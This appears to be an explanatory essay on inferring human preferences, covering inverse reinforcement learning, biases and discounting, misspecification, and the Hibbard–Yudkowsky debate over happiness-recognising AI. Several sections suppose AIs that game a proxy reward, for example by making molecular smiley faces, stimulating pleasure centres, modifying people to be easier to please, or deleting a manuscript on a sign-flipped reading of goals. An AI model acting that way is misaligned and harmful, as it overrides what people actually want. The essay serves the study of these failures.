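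The post suggests handicapping the ideal agent. Designers could restrict how far it searches, make it use evidence badly and give it every bias known to psychologists. The utility function would then not need to explain those biases. But any bias the designers missed would still end up in the utility function, "and we may never be rid of it". Somebody would also have to decide which parts of human behaviour are biases.

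### The unfinished novel

A LessWrong participant imagined a man who means to finish his novel but spends the day on the internet. An AI examines his mind and finds three impulses: to work on the novel, to browse the internet, and to have the novel finished. How the AI then arranges his life depends on which of these impulses it counts as wants.

| What the AI counts as a want | What it does |
|---|---|
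| Working on the novel | Blocks 90% of the internet. He writes more and misses browsing. |
| Browsing, and having the novel finished | Writes the novel itself and makes the internet more compelling. He misses having a novel to work on. |
| All three | Finishes the novel without telling him and leaves his days much as they were. |

If he complains, each AI can attribute the complaint to an impulse it hasn't counted. Another participant thought a powerful AI could find an arrangement that gave him both more writing and more fun online. It probably could, but his time is limited, and the AI would still have to decide how much each impulse matters.

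### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

They also give the AI π itself, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add no information. The AI's task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

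Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. The man at his computer might want to finish his novel, to learn the trombone or even to be injured, and have a planner that makes him browse regardless of what he wants.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises when the AI knows a person is rational. In that case, moving Maya's bakery to the other road showed whether she liked bread or left turns. Here π already includes what she would do wherever the bakery was, yet every reward function remains possible. An AI that acts on its best guess could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and others which implies that, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least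 half the worst possible loss. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

The example of the woman choosing fruit illustrates the difficulty numerically. With β = 1, the AI was 95% sure that she preferred apples after she chose three of them. Now suppose the AI considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, where β = −1 means that she tends to pick the fruit she likes less.

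| Hypothesis | Probability of three apples | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers apples, β = 1 | 0.391 | 47.6% |
| Prefers oranges, β = 1 | 0.019 | 2.4% |
| Prefers apples, β = −1 | 0.019 | 2.4% |
| Prefers oranges, β = −1 | 0.391 | 47.6% |

The two hypotheses on which she prefers apples add up to 50%, where the AI started, and the total would still be 50% if she chose a thousand apples. If the AI had begun 99% sure that β was 1, seeing her choose three apples would make it 94% sure that she preferred them, and no number of apples could take it above 99%. Her choices never change the probability that β is positive, so the AI has to get that probability from somewhere else.

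### Why simple explanations don't help

The theory that someone reliably picks the fruit she dislikes seems contrived. Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer simple ones. Freeman relied on the same preference for simplicity when he expected "Fred likes empty boxes" to be a longer explanation than "Fred is mistaken".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them (Kolmogorov complexity). If a pair fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives π, so the shortest program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum because each consists of π and a few extra symbols.

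| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man at his computer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and browses anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He always does the thing he least wants to do |

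The second row is the construction that made a utility maximiser of a falling stone.

A fourth pair is more worrying because it looks less absurd. Take whichever planner and reward function a sensible person would consider correct. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the correct account is that a man wants to finish his novel and is easily distracted, another account of nearly equal length is that he wants never to finish it and keeps failing to stop himself from writing. The second account adds only two minus signs, one reversing his goal and the other reversing how he pursues it. An AI that believed the second account would delete the manuscript.

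Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, partly because a correct account of human error would need so much detail. In an experiment by the psychologist Dan Ariely and others, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair has to specify how much of each price reflects a taste for chocolate and how much reflects the number, but the policy contains only the price.

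The speed prior that Freeman used does not solve the problem. The first planner runs about as fast as π itself. The second and third seem slow, because they have to run π once for every action they consider, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small change makes them nearly as fast. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would favour the first pair, and limiting only the planner's would favour the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them.

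### The comparison with physics

A critic on LessWrong objected that this reasoning would also discredit physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and its laws. They could instead suppose that the universe began empty and a single law lists everything that would happen, or that the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Nobody concludes from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

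The critic also found a gap in the argument. The correct account of a person may be complicated without being more complicated than the person's behaviour. The shortest program that produces the behaviour might simulate someone with the person's actual wants and biases. Each absurd pair would then be slightly longer than the correct one, because it has to contain that program and a little more.

The critic is right about the gap, which is why the claim remains a conjecture. Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, and an AI that knows π can predict what a person will do without separating the person's wants from their mistakes. He added that a designer could rule out the three absurd pairs with two bits of information, but others almost as bad would take their place.

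Filling the gap would not rule out the fourth pair, which always differs from the correct one by at most two minus signs. Those minus signs could matter more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow. They treat pairs whose lengths differ by less than some fixed amount as equally simple, but under the Solomonoff prior a ten-bit difference would make the shorter pair 1,024 times as probable. However, "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long in most programming languages, so the difference may be only a bit or two, and which pair it favours may depend on the language rather than on the person.

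Simplicity does help in everyday judgements. In one of the critic's examples, a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little and makes sure people notice when he does. We could suppose that he does care and has a separate excuse for each lapse, or that he wants to look generous. Most people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler, but they take for granted that he is fairly good at getting what he wants.

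Another participant doubted that brains contain a reward function. The critic, too, expected the best theory of a mind to have many parts, and thought people would have to argue about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on. The novelist's AI faced that choice even though it could see every impulse in his mind.

### What people assume about one another

People do judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions that do not come from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people generally move towards what they want, which would rule out β = −1. Another might be that when someone immediately regrets a choice, it was probably a mistake.

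*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences with Dennett's intentional stance, which an observer adopts to predict what something will do. An observer who wants to satisfy a person's preferences has a different purpose, and the attribution that best predicts the person's behaviour may not be the one that serves them best.

A designer could try to collect normative assumptions by asking many people whether the novelist is making a mistake, but people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also alter what people say about their own values.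 The designer would therefore have to decide whom to ask and how to ask them.

The LessWrong discussion also covered remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising". Such remarks seem to show directly which part of a person's behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong answered that a remark is more behaviour for the AI to interpret. On the sign-flipped account, the speaker wants to avoid exercise and is reliably wrong about himself. To treat the remark as evidence of what he wants, the AI must assume that people mostly mean what they say and know what they are talking about.

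Knowing how someone reached a decision can sometimes show what they want when their behaviour alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats everything he could hold except one unlikely pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either one, given what she would believe in each case.

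If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it had looked at the cards or at Bob. But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. With a human brain, someone would first have to identify which pattern of activity represents that probability. More brain scans would not solve this problem of meaning without a theory of how to interpret them.

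Another approach treats biases as efficient shortcuts for a brain that has limited time and energy and evolved in different surroundings. An AI could then work out what people's planners should look like. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which the popularity of contraception seems to refute.

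### Tasks with a known goal

*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes measuring the biases directly. Researchers would pay a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple, known goals, and watch them closely. The AI would learn how people turn goals into actions, then use that knowledge to interpret behaviour whose goal it doesn't know.

Suppose researchers offer the woman with the fruit £1 each time she picks the heavier of two apples, and she succeeds nine times in ten. If she wants the money, β must be positive, at about 2.2 per pound. The AI can then rule out that she chooses what she likes least, at least in tasks like this one. This relies on the normative assumption that she wants the money, which is very modest given how much the AI learns from it.

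It is harder to know whether the result carries over to other choices. Someone who is good at comparing apples may be bad at choosing a career, and nobody can assign people a known goal in marriage and measure how well they pursue it. The post sets a demanding standard for completeness. It argues that if people's decisions depend on the whole state of the brain, a model built from less information than a brain contains, which it puts at tens of petabytes, may have missed something. An AI probably doesn't need to know every quirk, since many make no difference to anything it might do. But it can't easily tell which ones it can ignore until it knows what they are.

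### Building biases into the model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make the assumed planner more realistic. Researchers can add details by hand, or a program can learn the planner from data. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman added details by hand in their 2015 work on "ignorant, inconsistent agents". According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Evans and his colleagues also showed that assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong conclusions when a person repeats the same mistake.

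A small calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose Nadia means to return a library book but fails to on ten evenings in a row. If returning it is worth 1 more to her than keeping it, and β = 1, she would fail on any one evening with probability 26.9%, and on all ten with probability of about two in a million. If keeping it is worth 1 more, the probability of ten failures is 4.4%. An AI that considers only these two explanations will put the odds at 22,000 to 1 that she wants to keep the book.

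A researcher could now add a third hypothesis, that Nadia wants to return the book but on 90% of evenings would rather do it tomorrow. Under this hypothesis, ten failures have a probability of 35%. If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, procrastination is now eight times as probable as a wish to keep the book. This improvement depends on the researcher thinking of the third hypothesis.

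False beliefs work in a similar way, as they did with Fred and his boxes. If Nadia walks to a library that closed last week, the AI has to consider that she may not have known, and it needs evidence, such as whether she saw the notice.

Psychologists often explain procrastination with *hyperbolic discounting*. The usual IRL model multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later. With any discount factor other than γ^t, people can reverse their preferences merely because time has passed.

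Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Membership costs her 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has joined, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0. Her choice depends on how she handles this reversal. A *resolute* person joins and exercises because she sticks to her original plan. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join.

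An AI that knew nothing about hyperbolic discounting would badly misread the naïve person, who pays for a gym and doesn't use it. But knowing exactly how she discounts isn't enough to work out what she wants. A second woman could be equally naïve and have the same k, but get 1 from owning a membership card, lose 1 by exercising, and get no later benefit from exercise.

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Value of joining, as she sees it | Value of exercising once she has joined |
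|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two columns match, so the women behave identically. With β = 1, each joins 73% of the time and, after joining, goes home 73% of the time. An adviser who ignored the delays would still want to send the first woman to exercise, because the whole plan is worth 13 to her, and to leave the second at home with her card. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with an end point, and for almost any mismatch between the person's discounting and the adviser's, some other reward function explains the behaviour equally well but would lead the adviser to recommend different actions.

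This result affects any AI meant to help people overcome procrastination, since it would have to plan with more patience than they show. It would need evidence beyond their behaviour, such as the first woman saying she wishes she were fitter. It would also have to decide whether what she planned when she joined the gym or what she prefers at the gym door counts as what she wants. Skalse and Abate point out that hyperbolic discounting leaves no unambiguous best policy.

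Rohin Shah and others took the second approach in 2019 and tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this planner as having many adjustable settings, starting out noisily rational and then adapting to fit an agent with systematic biases. They call the method a promising first attempt. It avoids their theorem by assuming either that people are close to noisily rational or that the program can learn the planner from examples whose goals it already knows. Both assumptions help to exclude the planner that always does the worst thing, since that planner is far from noisily rational and would fail any task with a known goal.

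### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small inaccuracy in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an AI that picked a reward function at random would usually have an error of about 0.5.

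| What the AI gets wrong | Guarantee about the inferred reward function |
|---|---|
| The value of β, provided it is positive | It ranks policies correctly, given unlimited data |
| The person's policy, by any amount | None: the error can be close to 1 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | The AI can't guarantee an error below 0.5 |
| The probabilities of what each action leads to, by any amount | The AI can't guarantee an error below 0.5 |

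A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. It changed how confident the AI was after three apples, but not which fruit it favoured.

The result about policies is less alarming than it sounds, because it partly reflects cases where people hardly care. Someone who picks apples 50.1% of the time and someone who picks them 49.9% of the time have nearly the same policy but opposite preferences. The scale ignores how strong preferences are, so it counts mistaking one of these people for the other as getting their preferences completely backwards. In practice, the mistake would do either of them very little harm.

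The result about discounting is more serious, and the deposits from potential-based shaping explain it. The amounts a person receives on arriving and hands back on leaving cancel only at a particular discount factor. If Maya's discount factor is 0.95 and the AI assumes 0.94, it may infer a reward function with deposits that cancel at 0.94. At 0.95, a deposit of 1,000 leaves a remainder of 10 every time she arrives, which makes the place look better or worse for her than it is. Deposits of any size are consistent with her behaviour, so the remainder can outweigh everything she cares about.

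Wrong probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the AI thinks a bus is late half the time. A reward function that adds 1,000 when the bus is late and subtracts 1,000 when it is on time adds nothing, on average, to the value of a trip. If the bus is really late 51% of the time, the same reward function adds an average of 20 per trip.

These are worst cases. An AI that favoured small, simple rewards would have no reason to infer deposits of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions it considers. But the restriction must not exclude the correct function, so the designer must already know something about what people want. Google Maps also shows that an inaccurate model of human planning can improve predictions, but a model can predict well and still infer the wrong wants.

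Human discounting makes the worst case harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably. An AI is unlikely to know a particular person's discount factor, γ, to within 0.01, and if people discount hyperbolically, no single value of γ is correct.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Some choices look like mistakes because the person is experimenting. Someone who has just started watching films may try documentaries and comedies before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An AI that treats each film as a considered choice will misjudge her tastes.

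In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer about such a person. She finds out how much she enjoyed each film after watching it, but the observer sees only which films she chose. How much the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

In one version, they assume only that she has *no regret*, meaning that the average enjoyment she loses by not always choosing the best kind of film shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find her favourite simply by predicting that she will most enjoy whatever she chose last. If she loses at most 20 units of enjoyment in total to early experiments over 1,000 evenings, she would lose at most 21 by following the recommendations of an observer who used this method.

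But once she has settled on thrillers, her choices don't show the observer how much she likes anything else, such as whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of estimating a learner's full reward function, there is some learner of this kind for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to time. This matters when the thrillers run out and the AI has to choose between comedies and documentaries for her.

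In the other version, her opinions of the films become accurate but her choices remain noisy, following the usual formula with a known β. The observer can then recover her whole reward function, up to an added constant, from how often she picks each kind of film. If she ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1 thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. An observer therefore learns more from someone who keeps making small mistakes in a known pattern than from someone who stops making them.

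Both versions assume that her tastes are fixed and that she is discovering them. She might instead have come to like thrillers because she watched so many. The observer would see the same sequence of films either way, and an AI that chose which films to offer her could have caused the change.

### Many people, none of them perfect

An AI could also compare people who make different mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that somebody can state, for each person, an upper limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The AI keeps only the reward functions that satisfy

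(best possible total reward) − (this person's total reward) ≤ ε

for everyone it has watched. Each new person can rule out more reward functions, and if the stated limits are correct, the true one always survives.

The limit acts as a normative assumption. A tight enough limit excludes the sign-flipped reward function, under which a competent person would be performing terribly, but not the degenerate reward function that gives everything the same value. Kim and colleagues deal with this by adding a second assumption about who is doing well. From the reward functions that remain, they choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

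The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and took the best route that didn't use the others. The researchers then used the inferred reward function to measure how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal, with 0 being a perfect result. They compared their method with a version of maximum-entropy IRL.

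| What the demonstrators knew | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Limits on error | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew a different single portal | Limits on error | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knew a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

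None of the demonstrators in the last two rows was close to optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past, so it learned almost nothing from the extra people. The other method came close to the right answer by combining what each demonstrator knew.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and produced a dummy call for the rest. The researchers measured how often the trained model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one. With their method, it did so 64% of the time after one demonstrator and 75% after five. With maximum entropy, the average was 32%, below the 50% that a reward function with no preferences would achieve.

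For real people, someone would have to set the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results, but this requires some independent way of recognising a good result. The method also works only if the demonstrators collectively know everything that matters. In the grid, at least one demonstrator knew about each portal. If everyone has the same bias, nobody demonstrates the better choice, and watching more people will not reveal it.

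## Extending inferred wants to situations never observed

Even if an AI has correctly separated people's wants from their mistakes in all the behaviour it has observed, it must still predict what they would want in situations where nobody has ever acted. A powerful AI will meet many such situations because it can create them. The first long argument about this step began with a proposal to reward machines for human happiness.

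### A machine that recognises happiness

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought rules such as Asimov's laws would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed instead giving machines an emotion, love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward.

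This version of learning by watching uses people's expressions rather than their choices, and expressions can show when people are unhappy with what they chose. The man who spends the day on the internet instead of writing his novel may look miserable by evening. Hibbard also saw a danger in simply maximising average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and attends most to whoever needs her.

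Yudkowsky saw a different danger, objecting on SL4 in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine, and that it would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that any intelligent mind would build a rich model of the world, in which happiness is linked to family life, food, freedom, work and friends. A baby, he wrote, starts out valuing touch, warmth and milk, and ends up loving its mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

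The example supports Yudkowsky's position at least as much as Hibbard's. Hibbard would not be satisfied with a tape recording, because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. A machine rewarded for the sound would have no such reason to refuse the recording, even if it knew a great deal about marriage.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the hard-wiring with two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises. Hibbard thought this would be safer because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

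### Yudkowsky's two datasets

The argument became more precise in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes his definition of technical failure as code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does. If a superintelligent AI had a hard-wired smile-recogniser, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

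In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to suppose that an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right category. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but the pixels don't show which category the programmer wants each photograph to go in. He illustrated this with a story about the US Army that he later said he had never managed to trace to a source. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on photographs they had held back for testing. It then failed in the army's own tests because it had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. All the researchers' photographs with tanks had been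 taken on cloudy days, and all those without tanks on sunny days.

Yudkowsky then described two datasets. The AI learns from the first, which contains three smiles as positive examples and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative examples. It encounters the second after becoming superintelligent. The table shows two rules that fit the first dataset perfectly.

| Items | "A person smiling" | "Anything with the shape of a smile" |
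|---|---|---|
| First dataset: 3 smiles | Yes | Yes |
| First dataset: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | No | No |
| Second dataset: 2 new smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Second dataset: 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | No |
| Second dataset: 3 molecular smiley faces | No | Yes |

The first rule is correct because it is the one the programmer had in mind, not because of anything in either dataset. A programmer who foresaw the problem could add smiley faces to the negative examples, but the AI might then accept lifelike miniature sculptures, and nobody can list everything a superintelligence might be able to make.

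A small case shows how little a learner can infer from examples alone. A black-and-white image with four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into "yes" and "no". After someone labels ten of them, 64 ways of sorting still fit. Each of the six unlabelled images is a "yes" in 32 of these and a "no" in the other 32. The ten labels therefore provide no information about the other six images unless the learner starts out favouring some ways of sorting over others, a preference that machine-learning researchers call an *inductive bias*. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, so almost everything a learner concludes about new images depends on its bias.

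In an earlier message that month, Yudkowsky (2006) had explained why he did not expect the AI to notice the problem and correct it. There is no separate AI to check the code against the programmer's intentions, because "The AI *is* the code." Early in its development, the AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number it could produce far outweighs the programmers' frowns.

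### Hibbard's appeal to consensus

Hibbard answered on 15 June 2006 that people constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and agree well enough to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with people about a category will learn to classify as they do. Some cases will be ambiguous, he said, but nearly everybody agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human.

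He also complained that Yudkowsky had picked an example that failed for trivial reasons. If Yudkowsky wanted to show that learning from reward must lead to disaster, he should use a superintelligence that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as humans change.
2. It counts people who have died as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
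3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or reduce their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on people who need help.
5. It models every human and what makes each of them happy in the long term.
6. It models how people's interactions affect their happiness.

Yudkowsky called this "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That was dismissive, but conditions two to six do depend on the first. Imagine ten billion people whose happiness averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI's recogniser wrongly counts smiley faces as people with a happiness of 1, the AI can raise the average to 0.996 by making a trillion of them. Averaging was supposed to remove any motive to change the size of the population, but it can't when the AI is wrong about who belongs to it.

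Yudkowsky's only comment on the first condition was that "recognise as accurately as any human" made the right answer sound like a feature of the data, and that "classify in the same way humans do" would be better. Hibbard agreed. But with Yudkowsky's wording, the first condition assumes that the problem they were arguing about is already solved.

Another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the AI could satisfy all six conditions by finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that nobody would recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which people associate with being active, loving others and doing meaningful work. Powell answered that he would not do this to people because he cared what they said they wanted, whereas the AI's only goal was to make them happy. Hibbard responded that people express their emotions partly through what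 they say, so the AI would take their words into account.

### Where they talked past each other

Yudkowsky showed that labelled examples do not determine how a learner will classify anything new, and that more computing power does not change this. Hibbard's appeal to consensus does not refute it. People agree about smiley faces partly because they have similar brains and use the word "smile" for similar purposes, and neither fact is in the dataset.

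Hibbard had good reason to think that a machine able to reshape the world could predict how people would classify things. Yudkowsky relied on much the same ability in CEV, as Hibbard later pointed out in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were mostly talking about different parts of the machine. Hibbard defended the 2001 design by describing what a superintelligence would recognise, while Yudkowsky criticised it by describing what its simple recogniser might accept. In that design, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, and engineers lock in the result before the intelligent machine exists. The intelligent machine may understand that a smiley face is not a person, but its reward still comes from the simple recogniser.

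The 2004 design combines the two parts, because recognition keeps improving along with everything else. It is also circular in a way that neither of them spelled out. The AI learns who is human from the agreement of those it currently recognises as human, so if it ever counts a talking machine as a person, the machine's agreement will help confirm the mistake. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he imagined molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

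But Yudkowsky showed only that the failure was possible. He wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if trained on the same examples. That is plausible, but a designer can supply more varied examples or choose a learner with a different bias. Whether a particular learner would generalise from smiles to smiley faces is a question for experiment, and in 2006 nobody had a suitable system to test.

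*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the dispute and repeats Hibbard's point that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. Hibbard had already called the smiley-face argument "moot" in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, but admitted what he considered the true error, which was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

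### Cases where people have no settled view

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, added a harder example for Hibbard than smiley faces. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly over whether ending her life support would be murder. An AI could not learn the answer from labelled photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody then was breathing on life support with a badly damaged brain. The considerations that matter in her case would not have affected the labels.

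Predicting the consensus doesn't work in cases where there is none. New technology tends to produce such cases, and people settle them, if at all, by arguing. An AI might predict how the argument would go, but it would then be extrapolating people's views rather than inferring them from what they have already said and done.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using two AIs. The first watches people talk and act and builds a model of the world that includes them, but takes no action of its own. The second uses the model to choose what to do. For each future it might bring about, it has a simulated version of every person explore that future through simulated sight and sound and rate it from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. It simulates people as they were when it began, so it gains nothing by altering real people to make them easier to please.

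In this design nobody has to label examples of happiness or state a rule for new cases. Hibbard compared it to machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language had overtaken those that follow linguists' rules. But the simulated people still have to react to an unfamiliar future as the real ones would, and the first AI learned to simulate them from familiar situations. The difficulty is now in predicting judgements rather than recognising happiness. That is probably an improvement, since a good simulation of someone would include the reasons behind their judgements.

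### The scorpion in the bedroom

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, states the general problem without smiley faces. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never met one there, so he has never had the chance to run away from it. People care about far more than they ever act on, including technologies that do not exist yet and disasters that have never happened. An AI may interpret every action it sees correctly and still have to guess at the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. It becomes more serious as an AI becomes more powerful. One that only picks the next song needs to know about music, while one that can do almost anything needs to know what people think about almost everything.

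One approach is to use statistics. Spotify can predict that someone will like a band they have never heard, because other people with similar tastes like it. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work in general, since many situations are too personal to have useful precedents and some outcomes have no precedent at all.

He points out that people can do this anyway. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and unhurt, and a scorpion threatens both. People want many things only for the sake of something else, so an observer who knows their more basic wants can often work out the others.

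His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake, and the sum covers every further outcome x that it affects. The impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x, given what the person believes:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x|o) + V(not x) P(not x|o)] − [V(x) P(x|not o) + V(not x) P(not x|not o)]

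His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. In this example, having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. If she believes that her risk of flu is 20% without the vaccine and 8% with it, the impact is −8 − (−20) = 12. If a sore arm is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 12 − 2 = 10 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and the vaccination would be worth −2.

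An AI that had only learned to associate Miriam with vaccinations might conclude that she enjoys them. It would offer her another after she became immune, and would have no reason to offer her a new pill that prevents flu. An AI that knew she got vaccinated to avoid flu could predict that she would want the pill but not another vaccination.

De Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning tends to make the first kind of mistake, because a utility function records how much someone values a thing but not why. This criticism is fair if the AI's description of the world includes vaccinations but leaves out illness. It is less fair to the method itself, since an AI using it could in principle discover that Maya turned left because of the bakery. He accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for representing such connections, but complains that researchers have not built them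 into methods for learning values.

### How far one want leads to another

To reason from one want to another, the AI has to know which basic want is behind the behaviour. Miriam might have had her flu vaccination to avoid being ill, to protect her elderly father, or because her employer requires it. If a company invented a pill that relieved all the symptoms of flu but left the patient infectious, she would welcome it if she wanted to avoid being ill, but it would not protect her father or meet her employer's requirement. Any of the three wants would explain the vaccination, so the AI needs to have seen her in other situations where they would lead her to act differently, just as it needed to see where Maya went after the bakery moved.

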